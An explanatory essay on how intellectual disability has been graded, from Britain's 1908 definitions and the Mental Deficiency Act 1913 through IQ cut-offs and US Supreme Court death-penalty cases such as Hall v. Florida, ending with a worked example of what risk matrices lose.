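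Doctors could correct a wrong placement. They re-examined pupils about three months after admission and then every six to twelve months, and parents could also ask for a re-examination. In 1921, according to London County Council, doctors sent 273 pupils back to ordinary schools and excluded 37 as imbecile. They also released 195 pupils over fourteen who no longer met the conditions for a certificate.

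Pupils who reached Standard II, a class for much younger children, returned to an ordinary school, but only up to the age of about twelve or thirteen. Teachers thought an older pupil would do harm in a class of small children, and the doctors thought he would learn more among special-school pupils of his own age. A boy who reached the standard at fourteen therefore stayed where he was, though he would have returned if he had reached it at eleven. Staying may have been best for him, but it meant that his school no longer showed which side of the line he was on.

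### Learning at school and earning a living

The school test of whether a child could benefit from teaching remained in use after the Commission defined its grades in 1908 by self-protection, earning and ordinary prudence. London County Council warned in 1911 that treating the two sets of definitions as the same caused confusion. A child who could keep out of danger was above the Commission's lowest grade, idiot, but the medical officer thought this ability alone was hardly enough for admission to a special school.

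The tests also gave different results for children who improved. Suppose a girl of nine learns nothing in an ordinary class, catches up in a special school, and returns at eleven. Under the 1899 Act she was defective at nine but not at eleven. By the Commission's definition she was never feeble-minded, because she had no lasting defect.

The two tests could place the same older boy on different sides of the line. The London County Council described pupils who became noticeably brighter once they began practical work such as mending boots. At fourteen, one of these boys might have a job and a satisfied employer but still do schoolwork at the level of a nine- or ten-year-old. The Council found it hard to persuade a court that he should stay at school. Other pupils could read simple text but needed the same instructions every day, so they were unfit for domestic service.

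Fry and colleagues describe what became of 58 young people who had left a special school in South London. Seven earned good wages, 26 had fairly regular unskilled work and eight earned small sums occasionally. Sixteen earned nothing, and one was a woman whose husband supported her. So 33 of the 58 (57%) had good wages or fairly regular work. Four others appear in the record as "acknowledged" imbeciles, although the 1899 Act excluded imbeciles from special schools.

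These figures come from one school, and the pupils whose histories the book prints had all entered it before 1899. "Fairly regular" was a generous description, because most of these workers moved in and out of jobs. According to the book, nobody could say whether they did so more than other young people of their class. Results varied widely among three brothers from the school. At 21, one was earning 14 shillings and doing well. Another, aged 25, had spent several years in an asylum and earned three shillings a week and his food from a greengrocer who took care not to upset him. The third had been in an institution since 1898.

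London's medical officer thought that the two tests still overlapped a good deal, since few special-school pupils could later compete on equal terms with pupils from ordinary schools. The Commissioners thought that at most 45% of one large group could earn their living "altogether or to a material extent". London estimated that another 10 to 15% of pupils could support themselves, and the medical officer suggested that the wording of the questions might explain the difference.

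Many people whom doctors later classed as defective had never attended a special school. Of 50 whose schooling London County Council recorded in 1931, 28 had attended schools for the mentally defective and 15 had attended ordinary elementary schools. Some of the 15 may have grown up where there was no special school, so doctors had not necessarily missed them as children.

### The Mental Deficiency Act 1913

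Special schools had no authority over their pupils after sixteen, and workhouses could not legally stop a feeble-minded adult from leaving. At the Wakefield workhouse, an inspector found eight feeble-minded women aged between 20 and 40 whom the master thought it unwise to let out. The master knew he had no right to refuse, but he kept them there by persuasion or by raising difficulties, such as asking whether they had friends to go to.

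The UK Parliament's *Mental Deficiency Act 1913* created a power of detention and used four of the Commission's nine classes: idiots, imbeciles, feeble-minded persons and moral imbeciles. It hardly changed the definition of idiots, but it removed earning a living from the definitions of imbeciles and feeble-minded persons. It defined imbeciles as people who could not manage themselves or their affairs, and feeble-minded persons as people who needed "care, supervision, and control" to protect them or others. Both definitions still required a mental defect from birth or an early age.

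A labourer therefore no longer changed grade merely because trade was bad. But a man who earned good wages and gave them all away was feeble-minded under the 1908 definitions, because he did not manage his affairs with ordinary prudence. Under the 1913 definitions, a doctor could reasonably call him an imbecile, although his abilities were the same.

The new definition of feeble-mindedness was also partly circular. Whether somebody needs control depends not only on their mind but also on who already looks after them and how much risk other people will accept. A doctor who thought that a slow young woman ought to be in an institution had already largely decided that she belonged in the grade that allowed it. For children the Act used a version of the school test, but a feeble-minded child now had to appear "permanently" unable to benefit from ordinary teaching. Doctors therefore had to make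 a prediction, which those in London had found difficult in mild cases.

The boundary between imbeciles and the feeble-minded mattered most when a parent wanted to place someone in an institution. A parent could place an imbecile of any age with certificates from two doctors. For a feeble-minded person, a judge or magistrate also had to sign, and the person had to be under 21. A father could therefore place his 30-year-old daughter in an institution without going to court if doctors called her an imbecile, but he could not use this procedure if they called her feeble-minded.

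In other cases the authorities had to show that a defective person was also "subject to be dealt with". This covered people found neglected, abandoned, cruelly treated or without visible means of support, as well as convicted offenders, prisoners and habitual drunkards. It also covered children whom the education authority reported as unable to benefit from a special school, or as likely to benefit from an institution after leaving a special school. Women qualified if they were receiving poor relief while pregnant with an illegitimate child or when they gave birth to one. Several of these conditions depended on poverty. If two women had the same abilities and each had an illegitimate child, only the one on poor relief met the last condition.

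Certification, the formal medical and legal finding that placed a person in a grade and allowed detention, usually began with a petition from a relative, a friend or a local official. Two doctors' certificates normally accompanied it, one from a doctor approved by the authorities. A judge or magistrate then saw the person, and had to be satisfied that the person was defective and "subject to be dealt with", and that an order was desirable in the person's own interests. A parent who had not brought the petition also had to consent, unless the judge or magistrate found the refusal unreasonable.

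The order had to state the person's grade, but the judge could make the order even if he thought the petition gave the wrong grade. So once a case reached court, only the line between defective and not defective mattered. This was the upper edge of feeble-mindedness, where London's doctors had found most of their disputable cases.

An order lasted for one year. The Board of Control, a new national body, could renew it for another year and then for five years at a time. The Board considered a report from official visitors, a report and certificate from the institution's medical officer, and the care the person would have outside. People who entered before they were 21 also had a review soon after their 21st birthday. A parent who had placed a son or daughter voluntarily could ask to take them home, but the Board could refuse, and the parent then had to wait six months before asking again.

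### Wedgwood's objections

The Home Secretary, Reginald McKenna, presented the bill in May 1913, saying that scores of thousands of people could not take proper care of themselves and had no protection. According to Hansard (1913), he expected it to provide for 20,000 to 30,000 people at first, about a third of the eventual number. After opposition to an earlier bill, he had removed a power to add new classes of people by ministerial order and any reference to "the Eugenic idea".

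Josiah Wedgwood, a Liberal MP, thought the bill would put 100,000 people into what were really prisons. He accepted that some were in desperate need, but he wanted the government to pay for more voluntary homes. He said McKenna himself had estimated the previous year that 99% of residents would stay in homes without locks. Wedgwood also argued that open doors protected residents, because managers who wanted people to stay had to treat them well.

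He accused the bill's supporters of proposing for poor families what they would never accept for their own. He argued that a rich family could pay for a private home or a guardian, while inspectors would enter only the houses of the poor. Leslie Scott, a Conservative MP who supported the bill, replied that it applied to every class. He also quoted Manchester trade unionists and co-operative women who wanted the bill, partly because working parents feared what would happen to a disabled child after their own deaths.

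Scott argued mainly from individual cases. One Birmingham girl, not yet sixteen, was doing well in a residential colony for the feeble-minded, but her mother planned to take her back to a home where her sister had come to harm. Such cases gave a strong reason for protection. But Scott had asked three women who worked with the feeble-minded for examples that would support his argument, and at least two of the women campaigned for legislation. Examples chosen this way could not show how often doctors and courts would detain the wrong people.

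One example was a boy whose school doctor noted violence, truancy, a mother who drank and "very little reasoning power". Another MP asked whether this was a feeble-minded case, and Scott answered that they all were. A single grade also had to cover both a man's ability in business and his conduct as a father. In another Hansard debate, an MP questioned whether a man who was feeble-minded in business but an excellent father should be locked up.

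Later that evening, Wedgwood objected to private hearings because he regarded the presence of the press as the best safeguard (Hansard, 1913). He wanted free lawyers for people facing a petition, and he complained that the institution's own doctor would report on whether each resident should stay. He expected most residents to remain for life, since people did not recover from feeble-mindedness as they might from insanity. McKenna replied that this was a "special" report, not a general one, and that "institution" meant a public one, but he did not deny that the institution's own doctor would write the report.

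The final Act allowed parents to attend private hearings. When a detention came up for renewal, the Act required the visitors' report and let the detained person, or a relative or friend, ask another doctor for a report. These safeguards were useful to someone with an active family, but a person who had nobody outside and did not know they could ask for another opinion still depended on the visitors, the institution's doctor and the Board.

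### How a placement produced its own evidence

At renewal the Board had to decide whether a person still needed control, but residents of an institution had few chances to show that they did not, because they did not have to find lodgings, look for work or manage a week's wages. Their behaviour in the institution was also weak evidence, since staff could say that good behaviour showed supervision was working, and that breaking the rules or running away showed a need for more of it.

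This way of reading good work was already familiar before the Act. Fry and colleagues report that 412 of 425 male patients at the Darenth industrial colony in Kent were working in about 1905. One patient's labour was worth 15 shillings a week to the institution, while keeping a patient cost ten shillings and sixpence. Staff said that the children there could do anything mechanical but "were only good when they were constantly supervised". Nobody could test that claim without removing the supervision. An institution also lost a useful worker when it discharged a patient whose labour was worth more than his keep, although this does not show that doctors wrote their reports with that in mind.

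A teacher's nomination of a child for a special school at eight could also bring that child before the mental deficiency authorities at sixteen. In 1930 London County Council recorded 886 feeble-minded people among the cases in its routine mental deficiency work. Of these, 551 were between seven and sixteen, and the education committee had reported practically all of the 551 as they left special schools. Wedgwood exaggerated in warning that children would pass automatically from school to institution, because a report could also lead to a guardian or to supervision at home, and doctors examined 81 people that year and found that they were not defective.

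The requirement to consider care outside the institution had a similar effect. It protected people from being turned out with nowhere to live, but someone who had spent twenty years in an institution was likely to have fewer friends, less work experience, and parents who were older or had died. The case for keeping a person therefore grew stronger the longer they stayed, even if their abilities had improved.

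Licence, a form of supervised leave, partly tested whether a resident needed to be detained. The resident could live with a family and take a job while the detention order remained in force. Success showed that the resident could manage with some support, but officials could still argue that this success depended on their power to recall the resident.

### Kathleen Rutty

In the late 1940s the National Council for Civil Liberties, which campaigned against detention under the Act, found that institutions were holding about 50,000 people. It calculated that 30% of them had been there for ten to twenty years. The best-known challenge came from Kathleen Rutty, whose detention began on 21 June 1948.

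Rutty had been living in a poor-law institution, where she was not receiving special treatment, according to ICLR's *Regina v. Board of Control and Others. Ex parte Rutty* (1956). A magistrate sent her to a mental institution on the ground that she was "found neglected". By early 1956 she was on licence in the care of her half-brother and had a paid job, as the Minister of Health later told the Commons in Hansard (1958). Her job could support her release because she was earning, but it could also support her continued detention because she worked under supervision.

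Her case went to the High Court as a claim for habeas corpus, which requires whoever is holding a person to justify the detention. Three judges, led by the Lord Chief Justice, Lord Goddard, heard it in January and February 1956. Her detention ended on 21 February, the last day of the hearing, after seven years and eight months. The court gave judgment on 9 March. She received no money on discharge and no compensation, though the minister said she had not claimed any.

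The legal points in the case concerned neglect and whether the magistrate had any evidence of it, not Rutty's intelligence. According to London County Council's summary of the ruling, a neglected person had to be physically suffering because nobody had taken reasonable care to provide essentials, and "found neglected" referred to a present condition, not one that officials feared might come later. This description was hard to apply to a woman whom a public institution was housing.

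Local authorities had long used the word "neglected" more broadly. London applied it to people whom doctors had found mentally deficient if an ordinary residential home planned to discharge them and they had no home to go to. The medical officer thought the only alternatives were to leave them in an unsuitable home or to put them on the street and wait until they suffered. This was a reasonable worry, but officials had widened a condition for detention without any change to the words of the Act. The ruling narrowed the condition again and threw doubt on many earlier orders.

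In July 1956 the minister told Parliament that hospitals had reported 5,732 people whom magistrates had found neglected while public or charitable bodies were already caring for them (Hansard, 1956). The Board had reviewed about 2,000 cases. It had discharged 330 of 536 people on licence, or 62%. People on licence were probably among the most able to begin with, but they had also had a chance to show how they managed outside.

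The other reviews moved more slowly. Nobody entered an institution on this ground after the judgment, but 4,455 people were still there in December 1957 because of earlier orders (Hansard, 1958). By March 1958, the Board had reviewed all similar cases, which the minister now put at 5,035, and 814 people had been discharged (Hansard, 1958). Nine months later, 1,957 had been discharged, and the minister said the remaining 3,078 were "unfit for discharge or have nowhere suitable to go" (Hansard, 1958).

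Discharges more than doubled in nine months without a new ruling on neglect, so many people had evidently been waiting for an official decision or somewhere to live, rather than for their mental condition to change. This does not show that doctors had misgraded the 1,957 people discharged. The minister said that many of those who remained needed care, and some of those discharged from their orders were staying in hospital as informal patients. The minister's answer also grouped people who were unfit to leave with people who had nowhere to go, so it did not show how many were there only because they had no home.

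One person's successful challenge did not free others held under similar orders. In Hansard (1959), the minister maintained that each order was valid until a court overruled it, and that a court might not find every similar order invalid. Someone who wanted to rely on Rutty's argument might therefore have to bring their own case from inside an institution, after a court had already found them mentally defective.

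The Mental Health Act 1959 repealed the 1913 Act, effective November 1960. While it was still a bill, Allen (1959), the honorary secretary of the National Council for Civil Liberties, wrote to the *Spectator* about the people hospitals were still holding under these orders. The minister had admitted that some would have left if they had had anywhere to go. She objected that the new law would make their detention legal even though they were not being held because of mental disorder.

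## IQ cut-offs, from Goddard's bands to the US Supreme Court

Intelligence tests made grading more consistent, and they seemed to offer a way to settle the borderline cases on which doctors disagreed. Trained examiners who set a child the same tasks should arrive at about the same score, and a cut-off score could replace phrases such as "ordinary prudence". But somebody still had to choose the cut-off, and the scores contained errors large enough to put people near it on the wrong side.

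### Mental age and IQ

The French psychologist Alfred Binet and his colleague Théodore Simon published a scale of short tasks in 1905 to help identify schoolchildren who needed special teaching. In 1908 they grouped the tasks by the age at which most children could do them. A child's mental age is the age at which a typical child does equally well, so a nine-year-old who does as well as a typical six-year-old has a mental age of six.

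A three-year lag in mental age means much more at six than at fifteen, so in 1912 the German psychologist William Stern proposed dividing mental age by actual age. Lewis Terman, at Stanford University, multiplied the result by 100 and popularised it in 1916 as the intelligence quotient, or IQ. A nine-year-old with a mental age of six has an IQ of 67.

The ratio doesn't work for adults, because people stop improving at these tasks in their teens. A man of 40 who did as well as the average sixteen-year-old would have an IQ of 40, although his performance might be normal for his age. David Wechsler, whose adult test appeared in 1939, instead compared people with others of their own age. Test designers now give each new test to a large sample and convert the results so that the average is 100 and the standard deviation, a measure of how widely scores spread, is about 15. On the bell-shaped normal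 curve, about 68% of people score within one standard deviation of the average.

A modern IQ score therefore expresses a person's rank within the population used to standardise the test. Designers scale the results so that about 2.3% of that population falls below 70, two standard deviations under the average, whichever population they use. A cut-off at 70 takes in about five times the share of people that the Royal Commission had counted as mentally defective.

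Average scores also rise as a test ages. The researcher James Flynn found that Americans' scores on the same tasks rose by about three points a decade for much of the twentieth century. At that rate, a test standardised to an average of 100 will have an average of about 103 ten years later, and only 1.4% of people will score below 70. When a new edition resets the average to 100, someone whose ability has not changed can drop from 72 to 69.

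### Goddard's bands

Henry Goddard, a psychologist at a New Jersey institution for people with mental deficiency, brought Binet's tests to the United States. In 1910 the American association of specialists in the field adopted his bands, which defined each grade by mental age. "Idiots" had a mental age of up to two, and "imbeciles" three to seven. Goddard coined "moron", from a Greek word for foolish, for people with a mental age of eight to twelve, because Americans already used "feeble-minded" for all the grades.

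These bands removed much of the vagueness of the British definitions. A labourer's grade no longer depended on whether a builder was hiring, and two examiners who agreed on a person's mental age had to assign the same grade. But the tests provided no basis for setting the upper limit of deficiency at a mental age of twelve. Goddard first tested the scale on residents of his own institution, who had already been judged deficient. He could confirm that they scored low, but he could not tell how many people outside the institution would score just as low.

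During the First World War, psychologists tested about 1.7 million American recruits and put the average mental age of the white recruits at about thirteen. With the upper limit for morons set at a mental age of twelve, nearly half of the white recruits would have counted as morons, although most had held jobs and run their own lives. The army's figures were flawed, since many recruits had little schooling or poor English. Still, by 1928 Goddard had accepted that only a small proportion of people with a mental age of twelve were feeble-minded. He meant that the rest could manage their affairs and compete for a living, so he was using the British test of 1908 to correct the numerical one.

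### Burt and the supply of school places

London County Council appointed Cyril Burt as its psychologist in 1913. In *Mental and Scholastic Tests* (1921), he argued that for immediate practical purposes deficiency should mean the lowest percentage of children that special schools had room for. In London this put the line at an IQ of about 70.

The rule is a defensible way to ration places. If a town can teach only a certain number of children in small classes, it is reasonable to choose those with the lowest scores. But the label then depends on how many places the town provides. On today's scale, a town with special places for 1% of its children would draw the line at about 65, and a town with places for 5% would draw it at about 75. A child with an IQ of 70 would be labelled deficient in the second town but not in the first. Local authorities before 1914 had differed in a similar way, but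 they had no number to show the difference.

A cut-off that officials set to fill classrooms could also affect children after they left school, because education committees reported many special-school leavers to the mental deficiency authorities. The number of school places in a town sensibly limits how many children it can teach, but it is not evidence that a particular child will need control at sixteen.

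### A line that moved fifteen points

In the United States, the main professional manual came from the body now called the American Association on Intellectual and Developmental Disabilities (AAIDD). Its 1959 and 1961 editions put the upper limit of "mental retardation", then the standard term, at one standard deviation below the average, or an IQ of about 85. The 1973 edition lowered it to two standard deviations below, or about 70. Justice Samuel Alito recounts in his dissent in *Hall v. Florida* (2014), a U.S. Supreme Court death-penalty case, that the association raised the limit to about 70 to 75 in 1992 and returned it to about 70 in 2002.

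| Edition | Upper limit of IQ | Share of people below it on a normal curve |
|---|---|---|
| 1959 and 1961 | about 85 | 15.9% |
| 1973 | about 70 | 2.3% |
| 1992 | about 70 to 75 | 2.3% to 4.8% |
| 2002 | about 70 | 2.3% |

In a country of 200 million people, the 1973 change moved about 27 million across the IQ line without any change in their ability. Far fewer lost a diagnosis, because the manuals also required difficulties in everyday life, and most people with an IQ of 80 have no such diagnosis. For someone who did have one, the change could remove both a stigma and a claim to services.

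The smaller shift of 1992 had less effect because most states did not adopt it. Alito, citing a psychiatry textbook, writes that only four states were using the new definition in 2000, while 44 kept the 1983 one. Someone with an IQ of 73 could therefore be within the limit in one state and outside it in another.

### Atkins and the death penalty

Until 2002, an American jury could consider a defendant's intellectual disability when choosing a sentence, but could still choose death. In *Atkins v. Virginia* (2002), the U.S. Supreme Court ruled 6–3 that executing an intellectually disabled person violates the Eighth Amendment's ban on cruel and unusual punishments. The majority reasoned that such defendants are less culpable, that the threat of execution is less likely to deter them, and that they face a greater risk of wrongful conviction because they may confess falsely or be unable to help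 their lawyers.

Chief Justice William Rehnquist and Justices Antonin Scalia and Clarence Thomas dissented. Rehnquist objected to the weight the majority gave to opinion polls and professional bodies. Scalia thought the 18 states with such a ban did not amount to a national consensus, and warned that defendants could fake the condition.

The ruling turned a matter of degree into a yes-or-no question, but the justices left the states to decide how to answer it. Daryl Atkins himself was hard to classify. One psychologist had testified that he was mildly disabled, with an IQ of 59, and another that he was of at least average intelligence.

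### Hall's score of 71

Florida required an IQ score of 70 or below before its courts would consider any other evidence of disability. Freddie Lee Hall, on death row for a 1978 murder, had taken nine IQ tests over 40 years, scoring from 60 to 80. The sentencing court excluded the two scores below 70 for evidentiary reasons, so his lowest remaining score was 71. His teachers had repeatedly identified him as disabled. Before *Atkins*, a judge had found substantial evidence that he had been disabled all his life but still sentenced him to death.

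To see how much one point can mean, treat an observed score as the sum of two parts:

observed score = true score + error

The true score is the average a person would get over a very large number of repeated tests. If the errors have no connection with the true scores, the variance of the observed scores (the square of their standard deviation, SD) is the variance of the true scores plus the variance of the errors. A test's reliability is the share of the observed variance that comes from true scores, so the errors account for the rest:

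error variance = SD² × (1 − reliability)

The square root of this is the standard error of measurement, or SEM:

SEM = SD × √(1 − reliability)

With an SD of 15 and an assumed reliability of 0.95, the SEM is 15 × √0.05, or about 3.4 points. Hall's 71 is less than a third of an SEM above the limit. If we consider only measurement error and treat his true score as normally distributed around 71, the chance that it is 70 or lower is about 0.38.

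That calculation treats errors of three points up and three points down as equally likely. For a score of 71 this is wrong, because more people have true scores just above 71 than just below it. People with a true score of 74 outnumber those with a true score of 68 by more than two to one. Both groups are equally likely to miss their true score by three points and get 71, so most of those who do have a true score of 74.

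The correction is known as regression to the mean. It shrinks the distance between the score and the average in proportion to the reliability:

best estimate = 100 + 0.95 × (71 − 100) = 72.45

The remaining uncertainty is SD × √(reliability × (1 − reliability)), or about 3.3 points, which makes the chance of a true score of 70 or lower about 0.23. Hall's most recent test was more precise than the one assumed here, with an SEM of 2.16. That SEM lowers the chance to 0.32 when only measurement error is considered, but the chance stays at 0.23 after accounting for regression to the mean.

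The lower figure would be better for somebody picked at random from the general population, but people with school records and family histories like Hall's average below 100. For a man from a group that averages 70, a score of 71 would hardly regress at all. Hall's history therefore affects how his score should be read, but Florida's rule stopped the courts from considering it.

### The ruling and the case for a fixed line

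Five justices found Florida's rule unconstitutional. Anthony Kennedy wrote for them that "Intellectual disability is a condition, not a number." A defendant whose score falls within the test's margin of error must be able to present other evidence, including evidence of how he copes with daily life. The Court did not decide whether Hall was intellectually disabled.

Alito, writing for the four dissenters, defended a fixed line partly by citing the burden of proof. States may require a defendant to prove that he is more likely than not disabled. In Alito's example, someone who scores 72 on a test with an SEM of 2 has a 17% chance of a true score of 70 or below. At Hall's score the chance is higher, between 23% and 38% on the figures above, but still below half. If the score is the only evidence, nobody who scores above 70 can meet that burden, so Florida's line gives the same result as the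 more-likely-than-not standard.

This argument works only if the score is the only evidence. About 23 of every 100 people in the general population who score 71 have a true score of 70 or lower, and Florida's rule gave none of them a chance to show it by other means. Alito replied that difficulties in daily life are a separate requirement and cannot prove low intelligence. But low intelligence is one of many reasons a person may fail to pay bills, so such difficulties should count as some evidence of it, even if they cannot prove it.

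Alito's argument about repeated testing was stronger. Florida let defendants submit as many scores as they liked, and he listed four valid ones for Hall (71, 72, 73 and 80), which average 74. If their errors were independent, the average would have an SEM of about 1.7 points, half that of a single test, and the chance of a true score of 70 or below would be under 1%. Kennedy answered that a flaw in a test, or in how examiners give it, can produce the same wrong result repeatedly. Old norms, for example, would raise all four scores. *Intellectual Disability, IQ Measurement Error, and the Death Penalty*, in a journal of psychiatry and law, lists only three scores at Hall's hearing (73, 80 and 71), so the choice of scores to combine is also open to dispute.

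Kennedy's margin of error also creates a cut-off. He used five points either side, which lets a defendant with a score of 75 present other evidence. Alito objected that professional bodies had chosen 75 when they believed one SEM could be as large as five points. On Hall's test, five points is more than two SEMs, and considering measurement error alone, someone who scores 75 has only about a 1% chance of a true score of 70 or below. The ruling raised the score above which a court may refuse to hear other evidence from 70 to about 75, so a defendant who scores 76 may now be in the position Hall was in. But fewer people just above the new cut-off are likely to be wrongly excluded than just above the old one.

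The justices also disagreed about how to count the states' positions. Kennedy counted 41 states where a man with a score of 71 would not automatically be eligible for execution, but 19 of them had abolished or suspended the death penalty. Alito left those 19 out because a state without executions does not need to decide how to apply an IQ limit. Of the 31 states that had done neither, he counted 12 that considered the SEM, 10 that did not require it and nine with no settled position.

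### Moore and the return of impressions

Bobby James Moore killed a shop clerk during a robbery in Texas in 1980. At thirteen he did not understand the days of the week or the seasons. A state judge accepted six of his IQ scores, which averaged 70.66, and found him intellectually disabled. Texas's highest criminal court rejected most of the tests as unreliable and kept only a 78 and a 74, which average 76. The choice of tests therefore moved the estimate by more than five points, which is more than one standard error of measurement on most tests.

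The Texas court then set aside the lower part of the range around Moore's score of 74, which ran from 69 to 79, because he had seemed depressed when he took the test and might have done better on another day. In *Moore v. Texas* (2017), five US Supreme Court justices rejected this. They held that because the range went as low as 69, the Texas judges had to consider how Moore coped with daily life, and that other possible sources of error did not entitle them to narrow the range.

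Texas judges had been using seven questions of their own to assess daily life, including whether family and friends had thought the person disabled, whether he could lie effectively, and whether the crime took planning. The Texas court had cited no medical or legal authority for these questions when it introduced them in 2004. They relied on lay impressions, as witnesses to the Royal Commission had, and favoured the popular idea of what a disabled person looks like. Ruth Bader Ginsburg, writing for the Supreme Court majority, held that the questions created an unacceptable risk of executing disabled people.

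The Texas judges had also counted living on the streets, mowing lawns and playing pool for money among Moore's strengths. But he had kept eating from rubbish bins after two bouts of food poisoning, and a doctor applying the 1908 definitions might have wondered whether he could protect himself from common dangers. The judges also credited his improved behaviour in prison. Clinicians advise against relying on skills developed in controlled settings, for much the same reason that good behaviour in a British institution was poor evidence of how a resident would manage outside.

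Chief Justice John Roberts dissented, joined by Thomas and Alito. He agreed that the seven questions were unacceptable, as SCOTUSblog reported, but would have upheld the finding on Moore's IQ. He complained that states could not tell how far they might depart from medical standards. According to the National Constitution Center, he accused the majority of basing a constitutional rule solely on what it took to be medical consensus. The history of the AAIDD's limit gives some support to that objection, since a professional body can change its limit for clinical reasons without considering the effect on death-row prisoners.

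### Hamm and several scores at once

*Hall* and *Moore* left open what courts should do with several IQ scores for one person. The question was still unresolved in May 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Cruel and Unusual Punishments Clause's Ban on Executing the Intellectually Disabled* (2026). Joseph Smith, on death row in Alabama for a 1997 murder, had scored 75, 74, 72, 78 and 74. A federal judge called it a "close case", considered how he had coped with school, work and everyday tasks, and found him intellectually disabled.

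The Supreme Court heard Alabama's appeal on 10 December 2025. The justices pressed the lawyers for two hours on how to treat several IQ scores and how much discretion states have, according to JURIST's *Hamm v. Smith* (2025). On 21 May 2026, the Court dismissed the case in one sentence, on the ground that it should not have taken it (U.S. Supreme Court, *Hamm v. Smith*, 2026). The Court did not publish a vote, but The New Republic inferred from the separate opinions that it was five to four. The lower court's ruling stands, and The Arc, a disability organisation, confirms that Smith remains protected from execution.

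Sonia Sotomayor, joined by Ketanji Brown Jackson, supported the dismissal because nobody had tested the competing methods in the lower courts. Even the state's expert had not averaged Smith's scores or combined them by any other formula. All three experts had looked at the scores alongside other evidence and used clinical judgement.

Alito dissented again. He described three methods that courts could use: a composite score, which combines the results mathematically; the median, which for Smith is 74; and, least formally, an expert's judgement about where the scores cluster. He objected strongly to an earlier appeal ruling in the case, which had relied on the bottom of the range around Smith's lowest score. He imagined a pupil who takes twelve tests and scores 100 five times, in the 90s five times, in the 80s once and 71 once. Under the appeal court's approach, a judge could not reject that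 pupil's claim on the scores alone.

The example is a fair criticism of relying on one low score, but Smith's record is very different. All of his scores were within eight points of the limit, and a composite does not clearly put him above it. A composite compares a person's total on all the tests with other people's totals. Few people score in the low 70s on five different occasions, so his composite is lower than the average of his scores, 74.6. The opinions do not give the correlations between his tests. If each test had a reliability of 0.95 and every pair correlated at 0.8, his composite would be about 72.3, with a 95% range of roughly 69 to 76. Under Alito's own rule, a court could not reject the claim on those scores alone. With correlations of 0.9, the composite would be about 73.5 and the lower end of the range would be just above 70. The method Alito called mathematically rigorous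 can therefore give either answer, depending on how strongly the tests correlate among people in general.

Experts also disagree about the direction of the likely error. Alito cited psychologists who think higher scores are more accurate because anxiety, poor sleep or lack of effort can lower a result and nothing comparable can raise it, although lucky guesses, practice and old norms can all do so. The AAIDD told the Court that when someone's scores are all close to the boundary, the true score may be even lower because of regression to the mean. But Alito defined the true score as the long-run average of repeated tests, and regression pulls the estimate of that average up towards 100, as it did with Hall's 71. The AAIDD's conclusion makes more sense for a composite score, which can fall below the separate scores.

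Thomas wrote a separate dissent in the U.S. Supreme Court case and wanted to overrule *Atkins* altogether. He noted that Smith read at the level of a sixteen- or seventeen-year-old and had never scored 70 or below. Alito did not go that far, but warned that without clear rules about IQ these cases would become contests between experts. The lower courts had said that the outcome in Smith's case largely depended on which expert the judge believed. Sotomayor replied that Alito's third method also depends on an expert's judgement.

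### From IQ bands to daily life

Psychiatrists have meanwhile given IQ a smaller role. The fourth edition of the American Psychiatric Association's diagnostic manual graded the severity of intellectual disability by IQ, with the mildest grade running from 50–55 to about 70. The fifth edition, published in 2013, kept four grades, from mild to profound, but based them on adaptive functioning, or how well a person meets the ordinary demands of life. It divided adaptive functioning into conceptual, social and practical skills. IQ remains part of the diagnosis, but the 2022 revision describes scores as insufficient on their own.

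The change returns to grading people by what they can do, as the Commission's definitions did, rather than by test results, as Goddard's bands did. Someone who needs help with money, shopping or personal safety needs it whether they score 69 or 74. Two people with an IQ of 65 may also need very different amounts of help, so a grade based on what they can do is more useful to whoever has to provide it.

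It also brings back some of the problems of the 1908 grades. Alito complained that inquiries into adaptive functioning depend on details such as how much a defendant earned or whether he cooked his own food. Earnings depend on the local job market, and cooking depends partly on whether anyone expected him to cook. In Moore's case, the state's expert discounted low scores on a test of adaptive skills because Moore had never had the chance to write a cheque or use a microwave oven. This caution was reasonable, but it also removed evidence in his favour.

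Modern assessors have better tools than the doctors of 1908. They can use standardised scales, question several people who know the person, and compare the answers with those for people of the same age. In Moore's case, clinicians looked for a score two standard deviations below the average in at least one of the three areas of skill, and he was about that far below in all three. But two standard deviations is another cut-off with its own margin of error, and the scores depend on what relatives remember and are willing to report.

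The purpose of the diagnosis also matters. A clinician usually wants to know what support a person needs, while a court in a capital case wants to know whether the person is less to blame. Alito argued that adaptive functioning is more relevant to deciding on support, and intellectual functioning to judging blame. His argument seems reasonable for a skill like cooking. But the ability to learn from mistakes or resist other people's influence is relevant to blame and also shows in daily life, and an IQ test measures it only indirectly.

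Outsiders find it harder to check a decision that depends less on the IQ score. Anyone can see whether a judge applied a limit of 70 to a score of 74, but not whether the judge was right to believe one expert over another about a defendant's childhood. Agreement between experts does not guarantee the outcome either. In June 2026 the Supreme Court declined to hear the case of Victor Saldaño, a Texas prisoner with four IQ scores on record. Totenberg (2026), in *Supreme Court declines to hear Texas man's intellectual disability case*, reported that he would probably be executed, although experts for both the defence and the state had concluded that he was not eligible for execution.

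## What grading loses: the case of risk matrices

An IQ cut-off divides a single quantity, but many organisations grade two at once with a risk matrix, a grid with bands of likelihood as rows and bands of severity as columns. An assessor places a hazard in one band on each axis, and the colour of the cell where the bands meet, usually green, yellow or red, gives the hazard's priority. Armed forces, public health bodies and weather services use these grids. According to the UK Ministry of Defence's *Safety Risk Matrices*, each axis typically has between three and eight bands.

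Likelihood and severity can often be expressed as numbers, so one can calculate what a risk matrix loses, which nobody could do for the grades of 1908.

### A larger risk with a lower grade

Suppose a warehouse owner rates the year's hazards on this grid.

| Chance of happening | Loss under £300,000 | £300,000 to £600,000 | £600,000 to £900,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Over two-thirds | green | yellow | red |
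| One-third to two-thirds | green | yellow | yellow |
| Under one-third | green | green | green |

The usual measure of risk is the chance of a loss multiplied by its size. A burst pipe with a 1% chance of costing £10,000 has an expected loss of £100. A fire with a 33% chance of costing £290,000 has an expected loss of £95,700. Both belong in the bottom-left cell, although the fire's expected loss is nearly a thousand times the pipe's. The risk analyst Louis Anthony Cox calls this "range compression" in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (2008).

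A matrix can also put two risks in the wrong order. A leaking roof with a 90% chance of causing £290,000 of damage is green, although its expected loss is £261,000. A flood with a 40% chance of causing £320,000 of damage is yellow, and its expected loss is £128,000. An owner who deals with yellow hazards first would start with the flood, whose expected loss is about half the roof's. The roof is green because its damage is £10,000 below a cut-point, and every hazard in that column is green, however likely it is.

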